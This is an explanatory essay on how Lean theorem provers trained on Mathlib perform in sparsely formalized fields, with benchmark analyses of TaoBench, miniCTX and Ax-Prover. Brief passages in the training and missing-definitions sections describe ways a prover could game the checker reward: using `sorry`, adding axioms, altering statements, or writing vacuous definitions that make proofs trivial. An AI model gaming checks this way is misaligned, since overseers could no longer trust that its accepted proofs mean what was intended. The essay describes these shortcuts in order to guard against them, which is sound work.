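# Do language-model provers trained on Mathlib work in fields with little formal mathematics?

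## How provers learn from Mathlib, and what a sparsely formalized domain lacks

A language-model prover is an AI system that takes a mathematical statement in a formal language and tries to write a proof that a computer program will accept. The program is most often Lean, a proof assistant in which people write definitions, statements and proofs as code. Lean checks every step automatically, so the result can also be used as a training signal. A laboratory has the model attempt a theorem several times, rewards the attempts that Lean accepts, and repeats this over many thousands of theorems.

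Most of those theorems use the vocabulary of Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics. Some fields barely appear in Mathlib, such as decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. A sparsely formalized domain is a field with few formal definitions, lemmas or training problems. Whether provers trained on Mathlib still work in such a domain is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on the kind of prover and on what the domain lacks.

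In their blog post *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other experienced Lean users call AI remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally. They also hold that mathematicians will need a comprehensive, high-quality formal library, on a scale nobody has yet attempted, to work with AI at the frontier of research. For a field outside Mathlib, the lack of such a library is therefore a greater concern than AI's general proving ability.

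### Lean, its kernel and Mathlib

Here is a complete Lean theorem with its proof:

```
theorem detach (A B : Prop) : (A → B) → A → B := by
  intro h a
  exact h a
```

The first line introduces two propositions, A and B, and states that if A implies B, and A holds, then B holds. Everything after `by` is the proof, which consists of two tactics, or commands that transform the current goal. `intro h a` assumes that A implies B and that A holds, naming these hypotheses `h` and `a`, which leaves B as the goal. `exact h a` closes that goal by applying `h` to `a`.

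Lean uses the tactics to build a proof term, an expression in its underlying logic. For this theorem the term is just `fun h a => h a`, a function that takes a proof of the implication and a proof of A and returns a proof of B. A lecture from a VIASM (2026) mini-course in Hanoi proves the theorem once with a bare term and once with tactics, and both versions produce the same term. A deliberately small program called the kernel then checks whether the term proves the theorem, and according to the Lean reference manual it does nothing else. A bug in a tactic can therefore cause a confusing error message but not a false theorem. The same is true of a mistake by a language model that writes the tactics, so nobody has to trust the model.

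Accepting a Lean proof requires trusting Lean's kernel. A 2026 post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, acknowledges that Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let a false proof through. People now run several checkers on important results. When Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that Lean's kernel and several independent checkers had all accepted it.

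A definition introduces a new notion in terms of notions that Lean already has. The kernel gives much less protection against mistakes in definitions. Xena's example is a short definition of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The definition looks right and compiles, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the claim is trivially false. The kernel cannot check whether a statement is faithful, that is, whether it means what its author intended.

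A lemma is a proved statement that later proofs can cite. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, gives the example of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which anyone who needs it can cite from Mathlib instead of proving it again. Much of a library's practical value lies in supporting lemmas, the basic and often dull facts about a definition that almost every later proof uses. Lean users call these lemmas the definition's API, a term borrowed from programming.

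In August 2026, Mathlib had 285,000 theorems, 135,000 definitions and 770 contributors, according to *Introduction to Mathlib*, a talk by Rothgang (2026), a member of the Mathlib Initiative. Many of the theorems and definitions are automatically generated, so the counts somewhat overstate the library's size. Hales gives 2.5 million lines of code. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says Mathlib covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial portion of graduate school mathematics and selected research topics. The official Lean overview lists algebra, analysis, combinatorics, dynamics, geometry, probability, number theory, and some logic and theoretical computer science. It does not list decision theory, game theory or economics.

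Mathlib's contributors also aim for generality. According to the Lean Community's *Mathlib's values*, they state definitions as generally as they reasonably can. For example, the library's calculus works over the p-adic numbers as well as the reals, and its manifolds may have infinite dimension. Contributors also make hypotheses weak and conclusions strong so that one theorem serves many users, and experts review what is added. A model trained on this material gets practice in finding a very general lemma and specializing it. That practice may help less with a local definition, one that comes with a problem or project and is absent from Mathlib, because such a definition will often be narrower and have few lemmas about it.

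### Specialized provers, general-purpose models and proof agents

A specialized prover, such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 or Goedel-Prover-V2, is a language model trained mainly to write formal proofs. In its simplest use, it receives a statement and writes a whole proof, often after long informal reasoning. Much of the information it needs, including the names of Mathlib lemmas and which tactics tend to close which goals, is stored in its parameters. This approach has worked well on familiar kinds of mathematics. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combined a trained model with search, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after training that drew on Mathlib.

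General-purpose models, such as the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, train on many kinds of text and code. Their training data probably includes textbook explanations of expected utility, even if it includes no Lean formalization of it. They have also had extensive training in reading and using unfamiliar code.

A proof agent is a model that repeatedly searches a library for lemmas, writes part of a proof in Lean, reads the error messages and revises. *Statopia* (Yao, 2026) describes an agent for statistics and machine learning with its own library, Statlib. The agent retrieves definitions and theorems from Statlib while planning and writing a proof, and Statlib grows through reviewed additions drawn from the agent's verified results. A library built this way does not have to be complete before the proving starts.

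These categories overlap, since a specialized prover can also run inside an agent loop. When an experiment compares a specialized prover without a loop to an agent built on a general-purpose model, both the training and the loop differ, so the result cannot be attributed to either one alone.

Researchers usually score provers by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is accepted. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and pass@k is the average of that quantity over the benchmark. Two provers with the same pass@1 can differ widely at larger k. If one has a 10% chance on every problem, and another always solves one problem in ten and never solves the rest, both have a pass@1 of 10%, but at k = 32 the first reaches about 97% while the second stays at 10%. A low pass@1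 in a new field could reflect either pattern, and extra sampling would help only the first prover. One attempt by an agent may also include hundreds of calls to Lean, so its pass@1 is not comparable in compute to that of a model that writes a single proof and stops.

### Training with checker rewards

Training starts from a model that can already write some Lean, because it has learned from Mathlib and other formal code or has learned to imitate existing proofs. The trainer draws a statement from a pool of problems, and the model writes a group of, say, eight attempts to prove it. Lean checks each attempt, which earns a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise.

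The reward program needs a few checks beyond Lean's own. For instance, the placeholder `sorry` lets an unfinished proof compile with only a warning. The program must reject any proof that uses `sorry`, adds axioms, or alters the statement, or training will reinforce those shortcuts.

The rewards then have to change the model. A common algorithm for this, group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt with the others in its group. If attempt i earned reward rᵢ, its advantage is

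Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and attempts with a negative one less so. Suppose one attempt in eight succeeds. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If four succeed, the figures are +1 and −1. A rare success therefore counts for more than a common one, which is what one would want.

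Now suppose all eight fail. Every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is 0 as well, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and every advantage comes out as exactly 0. Nothing in the group pushes the model in any direction. It makes no difference that one attempt may have been a single line from success while another was nonsense. (A group in which all eight succeed teaches nothing either, but there the model can already do the problem.)

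If attempts are independent and the model succeeds on each with probability p, all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸.

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that all 8 attempts fail | Average number of groups up to the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 66% | 3 |
| 0.01 | 92% | 13 |
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 125 |
| 0 | 100% | never |

The share of groups that contain something to learn from falls from five in six at p = 0.2 to fewer than one in twelve at p = 0.01, and the laboratory still pays for the rest. Larger groups help, but slowly. At p = 0.01, it takes 69 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. If p is zero, more sampling doesn't help.

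So training on checker rewards can make an occasional success reliable, but it seldom produces the first one. A prover that starts with a 5% success rate in a new field can keep training on the field's own problems. One that starts at 0.1% mostly wastes computing time unless somebody first finds it easier problems, such as synthetic ones, which are formal statements written by a machine for training.

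At least within a single problem, an agent gets more information from a failed proof than a model in training does. When Lean rejects the proof, the agent can read which line failed and what the goal was at that point, whereas the 0 that goes into the advantage formula during training includes neither detail.

### Missing definitions, missing lemmas and missing problems

The kernel checks a theorem about preference orderings by the same rules as a theorem about prime numbers, so it is no obstacle to work in a new field. Such a field may lack definitions, supporting lemmas or training problems. These are better considered separately because a field can have one without the others, though discussions of the problem tend to treat them as one thing.

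Nobody can formally state a theorem without definitions of the terms it uses. Buzzard wrote on the Xena Project blog in October 2025 that formal libraries lack the definitions that most modern research needs. In *O(1000) definitions for Annals* (Commelin, Kudryashov and Buzzard, 2026), a thread on the Lean community's chat server, he describes a survey that went through about 250 recent papers from the *Annals of Mathematics* and recorded every definition missing from Mathlib. No single missing definition affected very many papers. Buzzard listed about a hundred missing notions and guessed that adding fewer than a thousand would unlock essentially all of modern mathematics.

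Others in the thread thought this far too low. Johan Commelin would have said at least ten times as many, and Robin Carlier pointed out that one entry on the list would itself need a hundred or more intermediate definitions. Some undergraduate material was also missing. As of February 2026, Mathlib still lacked cuts, flows and edge colourings of graphs. Some fields outside pure mathematics have begun to fill their gaps. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, records new libraries for economic theory and for mathematical statistics in June 2026.

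A person or a model can write the missing definitions, but the checker reward doesn't measure whether they are right, and it may favor wrong ones. Suppose a model mistakenly defines "rational preference" so that no preference satisfies the definition. Every theorem of the form "all rational preferences have property X" then has a short, vacuous proof. Lean accepts the proof, and the model gets a reward of 1. Human review could catch such mistakes, but it quickly becomes a lot of work. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, and that the company Axiom's formal classification of the finite simple groups rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions that, as far as Buzzard knew, no human had carefully checked. His best evidence that those definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them. This is decent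 evidence for a classification, because leaving out a group would make the statement false, but it would be poor evidence for a theorem that an overly strict definition makes easier to prove.

A library can contain a definition but lack the supporting lemmas. In the same thread, David Holmes found the definition of an abelian scheme (a notion from algebraic geometry) very easy to write in Lean, but it was harder to prove that abelian schemes are commutative, one of the first facts anyone would want. Bryan Wang made the same point with a simpler example, saying that the definition of a group is of little use without the surrounding group theory, which is so large in Mathlib that it has its own top-level folder.

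A prover that lacks these lemmas has to unfold the definition and establish the basics inside each proof, which makes its proofs longer and more likely to fail. As a rough illustration, a model that gets each step right with independent probability 0.8 completes a five-step proof about 33% of the time and a twenty-step proof about 1% of the time. At 1%, eight attempts nearly always all fail. Steps in real proofs are not independent, but longer proofs are surely still harder to complete. An agent can avoid this problem by proving the missing lemmas first and then citing them, but a small specialized prover that writes one proof at a time cannot. The strongest systems now build up lemmas this way on an enormous scale. Hales recounts that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came to 13 million lines, generated in 11 days.

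Finally, a sparsely formalized field lacks problems to train on. Even a field with careful definitions and a full set of lemmas might contribute nothing to a prover's training, because nobody has turned its theorems into exercises. The model then gets no practice with the lemma names or the usual order of steps in a proof. A new library alone does not fix this, because the model needs training to get into the habit of citing its lemmas. General-purpose models should have less trouble if they can learn a new library by reading it, as they would any unfamiliar code.

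Taylor's account of Banach lattice theory, a branch of functional analysis, gives some support to that last idea. Once language models could write usable Lean, Taylor's colleague David Muñoz-Lahoz began a library for the field and had its core theory in place within two months. More than a dozen researchers in the field have since verified their own papers in Lean, and Taylor's instructions for doing so require only a subscription to a frontier model. By his account, nobody had to train a prover for Banach lattices. But experts in the field guided the definitions, and functional analysis is close to what Mathlib already covers, closer than decision theory is.

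## Paired experiments: the same mathematics under familiar and unfamiliar definitions

The Banach lattice project went well, but nobody formalized equally hard theorems in a field that Mathlib already covers, so the results don't show how much the missing library hindered the work. A paired experiment provides a comparison by stating every problem twice, once in Mathlib's definitions and once in unfamiliar ones, and giving both versions to the same prover.

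The main experiment of this kind is TaoBench. Taylor, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TAOBENCH*, took 150 exercises from a Lean version of *Analysis I*, an undergraduate textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao, and produced a Mathlib twin for each. (The first author, Alexander Taylor of UCLA, is not the Taylor of the Banach lattice project.)

Tao's Lean code suits the purpose because it duplicates a lot of Mathlib in slightly different form. In *Lean formalization of Analysis I*, Tao (2025) explains that the code follows the textbook closely and moves gradually from the book's definitions to Mathlib's. Chapter 2, for example, builds the natural numbers from scratch, and later chapters use Mathlib's. Tao leaves the exercises unproved in the code and does not intend to post solutions there, although readers may post their own. If a prover's training data included such solutions, it would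 do better on Tao's versions, and the measured gap between those and Mathlib's versions would be too small.

### Building the pairs

A textbook exercise won't compile in Lean without the definitions it uses from earlier in the book. When the authors imported whole chapters, the prompts became too long and often failed to compile. They therefore used JiXia, a program that analyzes Lean code, to trace every declaration an exercise refers to, directly or through other declarations. JiXia misses notation, such as Tao's `++` for "the next number", so an AI agent looked in the source files, copied what was missing and kept revising until the exercise compiled as a single file.

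The agent was told not to invent definitions, because it might otherwise have made an exercise trivial, for example by defining "is a Cauchy sequence" as `True`. It was also told to find the smallest set of declarations with which the statement compiles, and this requirement greatly affects what the results mean.

GPT-5.1 wrote the Mathlib twins. It produced valid Lean about 60% of the time from memory and about 90% with web search. It could not add its own definitions, and it revised each statement until Lean compiled it. GPT-5.1 then compared the two versions and started again if it judged that they weren't equivalent. Across the whole benchmark, it rejected 154 candidates because their meaning had changed, compared with 79 compilation errors.

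Three people who knew both the course material and Lean then checked the pairs. They graded 108 as fully equivalent and 31 as nearly equivalent, meaning that the definitions differ slightly but the point of the exercise and the proof strategy stay the same. They rewrote the other 11. GPT-5-Pro then checked the pairs again, and one annotator reviewed its results. The reported total is 33 faulty translations, so the other 22 were presumably found in that second check.

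About one translation in five was faulty despite passing both Lean's check and GPT-5.1's own equivalence check. The corrected pairs are probably good enough for the experiment, but this error rate is high for textbook analysis, where nearly every definition has a well-known counterpart in Mathlib.

### The size of the gap

Four open specialized provers, one of them tested both with and without long reasoning, each had 128 attempts per problem. Three general-purpose models each had 8.

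| Model | Attempts | Tao's definitions | Mathlib's definitions | Gap in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, no long reasoning | 128 | 38.0% | 54.7% | 16.7 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 41.3% | 69.3% | 28.0 | 40% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 37.3% | 70.7% | 33.3 | 47% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 22.0% | 50.0% | 28.0 | 56% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 49.3% | 72.7% | 23.3 | 32% |
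| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 52.0% | 64.7% | 12.7 | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 46.0% | 60.7% | 14.7 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 47.3% | 70.0% | 22.7 | 32% |

Every model did worse on Tao's versions. Taylor and colleagues report an average drop of "roughly 26%", which is in percentage points. The five specialized configurations average 63.5% on the Mathlib versions and 37.6% on Tao's. The relative drop is 41%, from a combined 476 problems solved to 282.

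Model size helped more with the unfamiliar definitions. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B beat its 8B counterpart by 12 points on Tao's versions and by only 2 on Mathlib's. All the specialized provers in the comparison write a whole proof at once. The comparison was also meant to include BFS-Prover, which writes one tactic at a time and receives the new goal after each, but the software it depends on did not support the Lean version that Tao's code requires.

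### Which exercises account for the gap

The authors sorted the exercises by the number of local definitions each one needs. On the 35 exercises with none, the models solved 67% of Tao's versions and 68% of the twins. This is a useful control, because it means that Tao's style of writing exercises is not a problem in itself. With five to nine local definitions, the gap exceeded 40 points. On the 34 exercises with ten or more, the models solved 6% of Tao's versions and 53% of the twins. (These percentages fit an average over six models, probably the five specialized configurations plus GPT-5.1. The 6% is then 13 successes out of a possible 204.)

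Most of the gap comes from the set theory chapter, which supplies 64 of the 150 exercises. The five specialized configurations solved 244 of a possible 320 there in Mathlib's version but only 83 in Tao's, a difference of 161 out of the 194 successes lost overall. On the other 86 exercises, they solved 54% of the Mathlib versions and 46% of Tao's. On the 25 exercises about the real numbers there was hardly any gap, and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B did slightly better on Tao's versions, solving 19 of them and 17 of Mathlib's.

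The headline number therefore mostly reflects results in elementary set theory. Tao develops this subject independently of Mathlib in Chapter 3 and connects it to Mathlib's Zermelo–Fraenkel sets only in an epilogue. The Mathlib versions of the exercises use ordinary Mathlib sets, for which the library has hundreds of lemmas, as well as tactics that often prove simple identities in one line. The split by chapter and the split by definition must overlap heavily, and neither alone explains why the provers failed.

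### Backwards induction

One of the two exercises the paper examines closely is `Nat.backwards_induction`. Suppose that P(m + 1) implies P(m) for every natural number m, and that P(n) holds. The exercise is to prove that P(m) holds for every m ≤ n. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved the Mathlib version in 64 of 128 attempts and Tao's version in none.

Tao's version introduces a new type of natural number, built from 0 and a successor operation written n++. Addition and order follow these rules:

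- 0 + m = m
- (n++) + m = (n + m)++
- n ≤ m means that m = n + a for some a

The most natural proof is by induction on the difference between m and n. Since m ≤ n, there is an a with n = m + a. If a is 0, then n = m + 0, and P(m) follows from P(n) provided that m + 0 = m. If a is b++, then n = m + (b++), which ought to equal (m + b)++. By assumption, P((m + b)++) implies P(m + b), which implies P(m) by the induction hypothesis.

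This proof relies on two facts, m + 0 = m and m + (b++) = (m + b)++. Neither is true by definition, because Tao's addition works through its left argument, so each needs a short induction of its own. (A less obvious proof avoids both facts by establishing the result for all properties P at once.)

Lean's own addition is defined by recursion on its right argument, so both facts are true by definition, while 0 + m = m needs induction. A prover trained on Mathlib therefore faces a familiar operation with the roles of the two arguments reversed. Lean does not automatically identify n + 1 with 1 + n, so a proof about one may fail for the other, as an example in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) illustrates.

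A reader of Tao's book already has the two facts. The source file for the exercise, *Analysis I, Section 2.2*, proves both near the top and contains about 40 named lemmas on addition and order before the exercise. It also registers the new numbers with Lean as a commutative monoid and a linear order, which makes several automatic tactics available. The TaoBench prompt contains none of this because the statement compiles without it.

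A prover can finish the Mathlib twin by finding and citing `Nat.decreasingInduction`, a lemma already in Mathlib that is nearly the same theorem and is listed in Tao's file as the counterpart. The other twin is mathematically equivalent but calls for a proof from first principles.

Even so, the two missing facts are very easy to prove, each by an induction of a few lines. The prover failed all 128 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of at most about 2%, against 50% on the twin. That is a very large drop for two such short proofs. The prover probably seldom tried to prove them. If it cites `Nat.add_zero`, as it would in Mathlib, that lemma is about Lean's own natural numbers and doesn't apply to Tao's.

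### The squeeze theorem

The other exercise, `Convergesto.squeeze`, gave the opposite result. It is the squeeze theorem for limits: if f ≤ g ≤ h on a set E, and f and h both converge to L at a point x₀, then g does too. Tao defines convergence explicitly. For every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that |f(x) − L| < ε whenever x is in E and within δ of x₀. Mathlib uses filters, an abstraction that covers limits of sequences, limits of functions and limits at infinity in the same way. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved Tao's version twice in 128 attempts and never proved Mathlib's version.

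Taylor and colleagues suggest that the explicit definition makes the proof easier. The prover takes the smaller of the δ that works for f and the δ that works for h, and gets L − ε < f(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ h(x) < L + ε. In the filter version, the prover must turn the bounds on E into statements about what holds "eventually" near x₀, and then find the right squeeze lemma.

But two successes against none is hardly evidence that one version is easier. If both versions were equally hard and two attempts succeeded, both successes would be on Tao's version a quarter of the time.

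The squeeze theorem and backwards induction exercises are unfamiliar in different ways. In the squeeze theorem, only the notion of a limit is new. The numbers are Mathlib's real numbers, so once the prover unfolds the definition, it has ordinary inequalities and can use all of Mathlib's lemmas and tactics for them. In backwards induction, the numbers are new, and unfolding the definitions leads to nothing that Mathlib covers.

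Much of decision theory should resemble the squeeze theorem in this respect. Expected utility, for instance, is a sum or integral of real numbers. But axioms for preferences over acts may be closer to Tao's set theory.

### Unfamiliar definitions or missing lemmas?

TaoBench concludes that the main bottleneck is limited generalization across definitional frameworks, and that the provers cannot reason well with unfamiliar definitions in the prompt. This may be right, but the benchmark can't establish it, because Tao's versions differ from their counterparts both in using unfamiliar definitions and in lacking most of the lemmas about them. The paper acknowledges in footnotes that successful proofs often need material from outside the supplied context, and it leaves finding everything useful to future work.

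The steep decline with the number of local definitions fits either explanation, because each additional definition introduces a notion that is absent from the prover's training data and has no supporting lemmas. It also makes the prompt longer. The specialized provers had at most 8,192 tokens for reasoning, and a prover that has to establish basic facts first will use these up sooner.

The provers were also run on Tao's statements with the local definitions removed from the prompt. The five configurations then solved 202 problems between them, down from 282. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B fell from 74 to 46, and Kimina-Prover-8B only from 33 to 30. Many of the problems they still solved had no local definitions or used notions close to Mathlib's, such as the rational numbers. Some of those proofs used Mathlib's constructions to avoid the main difficulty of the exercise.

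Taylor and colleagues call the decline relatively modest and add that local definitions can be actively harmful. The results don't support the second claim, since every prover did better with the definitions than without them. The strongest lost 28 of its 74 solutions when the definitions were removed, so provers evidently make some use of new definitions. The test had no condition with extra lemmas. The direct way to separate the two explanations would be to put Tao's 40 lemmas back into the prompt and see how much of the gap closes. Other researchers have run similar tests by supplying whole libraries.

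GPT-5.1's results provide some evidence that a model can cope with missing lemmas. On the set theory twins, GPT-5.1 solved 51 and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 52, but on Tao's versions of the same 64 exercises, GPT-5.1 solved 41 and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 25. GPT-5.1 may handle new definitions better, or it may more often prove the lemmas it needs. Either way, a large part of the loss comes from the specialized prover rather than the sparseness of the field, so someone starting work in a new field could avoid that part by choosing a different model.

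### Different numbers of attempts, and older models

The specialized provers had 128 attempts per problem and the general models had 8, so their scores need to be compared with care. On Tao's versions, GPT-5.1 beat every specialized prover despite this disadvantage, and more attempts could not have lowered its score. On the Mathlib versions, the difference in attempts weakens the paper's claim that specialized provers do better with familiar definitions. GPT-5.1 trailed Goedel-Prover-V2-32B by 8 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 trailed it by fewer than 3, and more attempts might well have closed both gaps.

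A gap can also widen and then narrow as the number of attempts increases. Suppose a model has a 50% chance per attempt on every Mathlib version and a 5% chance on every Tao version. With one attempt, the gap is 45 points. With 8 attempts, the model solves 99.6% of the Mathlib versions and 34% of the Tao versions, a gap of 66 points. With 128 attempts, it solves nearly every problem in both sets, and the gap almost disappears. So the smaller gaps of the general-purpose models, 13 to 23 points against 17 to 33, do not by themselves show that these models are less sensitive to unfamiliar definitions. An attempt by a large model also takes more compute than an attempt by a 7B model.

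All eight models in the table date from 2025. The benchmark's project page, *TaoBench*, covers only the original runs, and nobody seems to have published results for a later model. Progress on other benchmarks has been fast. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol in a simple loop with Lean, and it solved 90 of the 100 problems in FATE-X, a benchmark of algebra at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam. In the same loop, the inexpensive DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43, more than the 34 reported for the specialized prover Leanstral 1.5.

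An agent in this kind of loop can prove m + 0 = m first and then cite it, which removes much of the difficulty in backwards induction. Current agents would probably solve most of Tao's exercises. But FATE-X does not pair its problems with versions that use other definitions, so these scores don't show how much of the gap remains or how much extra computation an agent needs when the definitions are unfamiliar.

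### The Natural Number Game with scrambled names

A smaller experiment keeps the lemmas in place and changes only how familiar the material looks. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) uses 68 theorems from the Natural Number Game, a set of Lean puzzles in which players build up arithmetic from the Peano axioms. The theorems cover addition, multiplication, powers and inequalities. Each prompt contains the definitions, the earlier theorems and a list of permitted tactics. The models can't use Mathlib or powerful automatic tactics such as `simp` and `linarith`, so they have to work with elementary steps like rewriting and induction.

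The mathematics is close to that of Tao's Chapter 2, but when a theorem depends on m + 0 = m, the prompt includes that fact.

Li then scrambled the names of all definitions, operators, axioms and theorems. At noise level λ, the program replaced each character with probability λ^2.5, inserted characters at 0.4 times that rate, and deleted them at 0.3 times that rate. The six levels ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. At λ = 0.4 about 10% of characters change, at 0.8 about 57%, and at 1 a name like `add_comm` becomes a random string. Five models tried to prove every theorem five times at each level without feedback from Lean, for a total of 2,040 attempts per model.

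| Model | p-value for a change in accuracy | Li's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0001 | significant drop |
| GPT-4o | 0.024 | significant drop |
| GPT-5 | 0.086 | no significant drop |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.157 | no significant drop |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 0.308 | no significant drop |

All five models took significantly longer on the scrambled versions. Li concludes that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, keep the same accuracy without meaningful names, while the other models depend on the names. The claim about reasoning models is too strong. Each test compares six noise levels with only five runs at each, so it could easily miss a moderate drop, and GPT-5's p-value is not far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Partly scrambled names sometimes lowered accuracy more than fully scrambled ones, possibly because a half-recognizable name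 misleads the model.

The 7B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved neither of the two TaoBench exercises on Tao's natural numbers. In Li's experiment, which used nonsense names but supplied the earlier theorems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 showed no clear loss. Together, these results suggest an answer to a question TaoBench leaves open, which is that the missing lemmas hurt performance more than the unfamiliar appearance did.

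The evidence is weak. Li does not give the size of the version tested, which may have been larger than 7B, and the experiment has no condition without the lemmas. Renaming a concept is also a much smaller change than introducing a new one. Li concedes that the scrambled theory still has the structure of Peano arithmetic, which a model might recognize, although no model's output mentioned this.

In *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026), Mathlib stayed in place, and experts instead rewrote 30 problems into equivalent forms that look quite different. One original problem is about all weighted averages of three given points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, and its rewrite is about the smallest convex set containing the same points. Most models solved the originals substantially more often than the rewrites, so a prover can be sensitive to the form of a statement even when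 it has all of Mathlib's lemmas.

The sample is small, however. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 22% of the whole benchmark, and GPT-5.4 solved 11% without a Lean loop. At those rates, a model would solve only three to seven of the 30 originals. The rewrites can also be harder to prove. In the example, the prover has to know or show that the smallest convex set containing three points consists of their weighted averages. That fact is itself a lemma, so here too, changing the form of the statement changes which lemmas the proof needs.

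## Benchmarks from quantum theory, abstract algebra, category theory and software verification

TaoBench kept the mathematics the same and changed the definitions. Most other evidence comes from benchmarks that take all their problems from a new field, so both the mathematics and the definitions change, which makes the results harder to interpret. But these problems are closer to what someone starting work in a new field would face, and researchers have run newer systems on several of the benchmarks.

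### Theorems from unfamiliar projects

*miniCTX* (Hu, Zhu and Welleck, 2025) was an early attempt to test provers on material new to them. Researchers at the time mostly used competition problems, which need no project definitions, or held-out theorems from Mathlib, whose definitions the provers had trained on. In *miniCTX*, the proof alone might be new to the prover, or the surrounding definitions and lemmas too, or the whole project. The benchmark has 762 theorems from six Lean sources, including projects on the prime number theorem, high-energy physics and scientific computing. Each theorem comes with the code that precedes it in its file.

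To find out whether that code helps, Hu and colleagues trained a small model on Mathlib in two ways. One version saw only the current goal before choosing each tactic, and it proved 19.5% of the test theorems. The other also saw part of the file and proved 35.9%. GPT-4o, given eight attempts at a whole proof, proved 11.7% of the test theorems without the file and 27.1% with it. On miniF2F, a set of competition problems, the two versions of the small model scored almost the same, 32.8% and 33.6%.

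So both models used definitions and lemmas that were new to them. The small model had practised reading files only on Mathlib, yet on the scientific computing theorems the version that read the file scored 46%, against 20% for the version that didn't. At least the skill of reading files carries over from Mathlib to other projects.

A smaller test, on theorems from one file about entropy, measured how much each part of the file helps a model. GPT-4o solved 8% of the theorems with no context and 9% with the imports and definitions. Adding the statements of earlier lemmas raised this to 22%, and adding their proofs raised it to 34%. The small trained model gained less from each addition, going from 25% with definitions to 27% and then 33%. The test covers only one file and uses an old model, but the results fit the suspicion from TaoBench that missing lemmas hurt more than unfamiliar definitions.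 They also suggest that the first proofs people write in a new field help a model as examples, in addition to the facts they establish.

The results by source are less encouraging for anyone who hopes to measure transfer by comparing fields:

| Source of theorems | Average length of human proofs | Solved by the model that read the file |
|---|---|---|
| SciLean (scientific computing) | 1.8 lines | 45.7% |
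| Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa project, chosen for dependence on other files | 2.7 lines | 44.2% |
| HepLean (high-energy physics) | 3.1 lines | 60.7% |
| Prime number theorem project | 3.3 lines | 40.0% |
| Recent additions to Mathlib | 6.1 lines | 34.0% |
| *How to Prove It* (textbook) | 10.7 lines | 15.6% |
| Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa project, chosen at random | 27.2 lines | 5.6% |

The success rate falls almost exactly in line with proof length, and the subject seems to matter little. High-energy physics has the highest score, while new theorems from Mathlib are in the lower half. A low score in a new field may therefore just mean that the chosen theorems have long proofs.

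### Quantum theory and abstract algebra

*Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici et al., 2026) makes the best-known claim that specialized provers fail outside the fields they were trained on. Ax-Prover is a proof agent that runs on a general-purpose model, here Claude Sonnet 4, and the team built two datasets to test it.

AbstractAlgebra has 100 exercises from the opening chapters of a standard textbook by Dummit and Foote. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote the Lean statements using Mathlib's definitions, and the team did not let it add new ones. QuantumTheorems has 134 problems. Its files define notions such as quantum states and measurement projectors locally, because Mathlib lacks them. Claude Opus drafted these statements and a quantum physicist corrected them. The easy problems in QuantumTheorems have proofs of up to 10 lines, and the intermediate ones have proofs of 10 to 50 lines.

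| Problems | Ax-Prover | Claude Sonnet 4 without tools | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | Kimina-Prover-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuantumTheorems, easy | 100% | 54% | 88% | 72% |
| QuantumTheorems, intermediate | 92% | 18% | 48% | 34% |
| AbstractAlgebra, all | 64% | 8% | 24% | 13% |

(The paper also prints totals for QuantumTheorems, but no single mix of easy and intermediate problems reproduces them for all four systems, so the separate rows are safer to use.)

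Breen and colleagues' agent did far better than the specialized provers, but iterating with Lean probably accounts for much of its advantage. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 18% to 92% on the intermediate problems once it had tools. Breen and colleagues conclude that specialized provers struggle with definitions missing from Mathlib, while their agent adapts. If specialized training were the main handicap in quantum theory, though, Claude should have beaten DeepSeek-Prover-V2 when neither had tools. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 instead did better in every row of the results, including those with local definitions.

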